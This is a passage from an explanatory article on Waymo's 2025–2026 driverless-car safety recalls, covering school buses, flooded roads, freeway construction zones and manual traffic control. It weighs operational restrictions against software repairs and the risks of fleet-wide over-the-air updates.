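The cause of the original behaviour is reasonably clear, although the explanation comes from Waymo. Investigators have established what the car and the agent did in the January incident, but not why the agent answered "No", what the agent could see, or whether the car had other grounds for moving. The NTSB is still determining the probable cause of this and the other Austin incidents. Nobody has published an explanation for the other violations after the fix, so it would be premature to blame them all on remote assistance or on the fault that Waymo had tried to repair.

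The public counts don't show how many later incidents there were. The letter NHTSA cited in November 2025 already listed 19 of the 23 incidents Austin had documented by late January, so the later incidents, which NHTSA says are most of those it counted, must include some from other places, later months or Waymo's own reports. The agency keeps the total and the manufacturer's figures confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

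The fix may have had some effect even though most of the violations NHTSA counted came after it. The fleet drove fewer than 20 million miles between the wide deployment of the faulty release and the end of the repair, but about 100 million in the first half of 2026 alone. If NHTSA's count covers that period, a fix that cut violations per mile by three-quarters could still leave more violations after it than before. That would be an improvement, but it would fall well short of the recall's purpose, which was to keep the cars stopped.

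Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has received no citations since March. According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), the company will also answer NHTSA's questions and supports further discussion of how recalls should work for driving software that changes over time.

At the rate of 12 citations in seven weeks, the about 20 school weeks between April and early November would have produced more than 30, but there were none. Chance can't explain that difference, so the cars have probably become better around school buses, unless schools and police have changed how they issue citations. But a citation requires a camera or a witness and someone who decides to issue it, and the first event that Waymo identified in September 2025 did not lead to one. The number of times a car passed an active school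 bus, with the miles driven and the software version, would be much better evidence.

### Flooded roads and freeway works

Waymo responded differently to a fault that appeared on 20 April 2026. An empty car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from driving when and where faster roads were at higher risk of flooding. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with the fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The company called the restriction an interim remedy and was still developing the final one on 11 May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

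Freeway construction zones proved harder. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet identified closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the defect to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

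Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall on 8 June and began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it detected it might be inside one. Waymo also let remote agents do more to help a car that had entered one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

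Even so, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. Three cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, another Waymo car tried to overtake police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

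California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from testing or operating its driverless cars on the state's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department called the cars' repeated entry into active construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective action. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has effectively corrected the problem. According to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), Waymo stressed that the Burlingame incident involved no collisions or injuries, and it also temporarily restricted its freeway driving in other markets.

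On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still developing the remedy. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of him. Waymo had completed a software update for this problem on 6 November. Each recall appears to cover the entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers.

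| Recall | What the cars did | First response | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Drove on past stopped buses | Hotfix while service continued | Installed by 17 November 2025. NHTSA is reviewing it. |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Slowed for deep water but did not stop | Restrictions on the same day | Still in development on 11 May |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | Entered construction zones at speed | Restrictions on freeway driving | Installed by 29 June |
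| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | No driverless freeway trips | Still in development in late November |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for an officer's signals | Software update | Installed by 6 November |

Waymo has not published enough about the November closed-lane incidents to show whether they had the same causes as those in May. The June update might have fixed some causes and left others, or a later release might have introduced a new one. The June recall covered systems dating back to March 2022, so that defect, unlike the school bus defect, didn't come from a single recent release.

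### Why the restriction came first

A developer can narrow the operational design domain before it knows what is wrong. To keep a car off freeways, engineers mark them as unavailable on its map. They can then check every planned route for a freeway, which is much simpler than checking whether a network recognises every arrangement of cones. The driving software doesn't change, so there is no risk that retraining will damage something else.

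A repair takes longer than a restriction because engineers have to find the cause, collect examples, change the software and test it again. Waymo could apply the restriction for the flooded road within hours. A hurried retraining might have taught the cars to stop for every puddle, including on fast roads where stopping could cause a crash.

Restrictions have weaknesses too. The restriction on flooded roads depends on weather information and maps, so it may not help when a water main bursts on a dry day. Cars that avoid freeways make longer trips on city streets, with more pedestrians and intersections. A restriction also has to match the danger closely enough to be useful. A map can't easily exclude school buses, because they can stop on almost any residential street. But they run at predictable times, so the Austin district asked for a pause on school mornings and afternoons. Waymo would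 have lost some of its busiest hours. Given the doubts about the later violations, the pause would also have protected children more reliably than a hotfix whose effect nobody had yet measured on the road.

Restricting the cars also makes it harder to show that a repair works. There were 11 reported closed-lane incidents in the 40 days to 9 November. With the same amount of freeway driving per day, Waymo would need about 22 days without an incident to show with 95% confidence that it had at least halved the rate. It can't drive that much during the ban, but it plans to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car. If those tests covered a fiftieth of the earlier daily mileage, collecting the same evidence would take about three years, and longer if incidents tend to cluster. Waymo will therefore have to rely heavily on simulations and closed-course tests of construction zones,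 and then return to freeways in small steps.

### One repair, one fault

Waymo can repair its whole fleet quickly because it owns every car. It installed the school bus hotfix on 3,067 vehicles in 12 days and the June freeway update on 3,871 in 13 days. Tesla also sends its software remedies over the air, but customers own most of its cars, and two years after the Autopilot recall a few still hadn't received the update. Recalls that require a garage visit usually reach far fewer vehicles. A successful update also improves every car in the fleet, while a human driver who learns from a mistake near a school bus improves only their own driving.

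The same arrangement gives every car the same fault. The freeway clusters are consistent with this: five cars in Phoenix on 19 April, seven in the Bay Area on 18 May and three near Burlingame on 9 November. Human drivers copy each other's mistakes too, as the vehicles that passed the Austin bus suggest, but those drivers didn't all pick up the habit from a change made on 20 August. An update can introduce a new fault into thousands of cars at once, and no car will drive more carefully because of its own experience until the next update.

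A slower rollout reduces this risk, but it also delays repairs. The last of the 12 school bus citations came on 14 November, nine days after the hotfix had started to reach the fleet. Developers therefore have reason to treat new features and repairs differently. An update that adds a feature can stay on a small number of cars for weeks. A tested repair for a known danger should spread faster, and cars that don't have it yet can operate under a restriction.

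The trade-off will become sharper as fleets grow. Claims Journal reported in October 2026 that Waymo planned to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars, about five times its size at the time. A fleet that drives five times as far will encounter a rare fault about five times as soon, so engineers may notice it after the same number of incidents as before. But the incidents continue while they diagnose and repair it. If a fault causes two incidents a week in today's fleet and takes eight weeks to repair, about 16 more will occur in that time. The larger fleet would have about 80, unless the company finds the cause faster or restricts the cars in the meantime.
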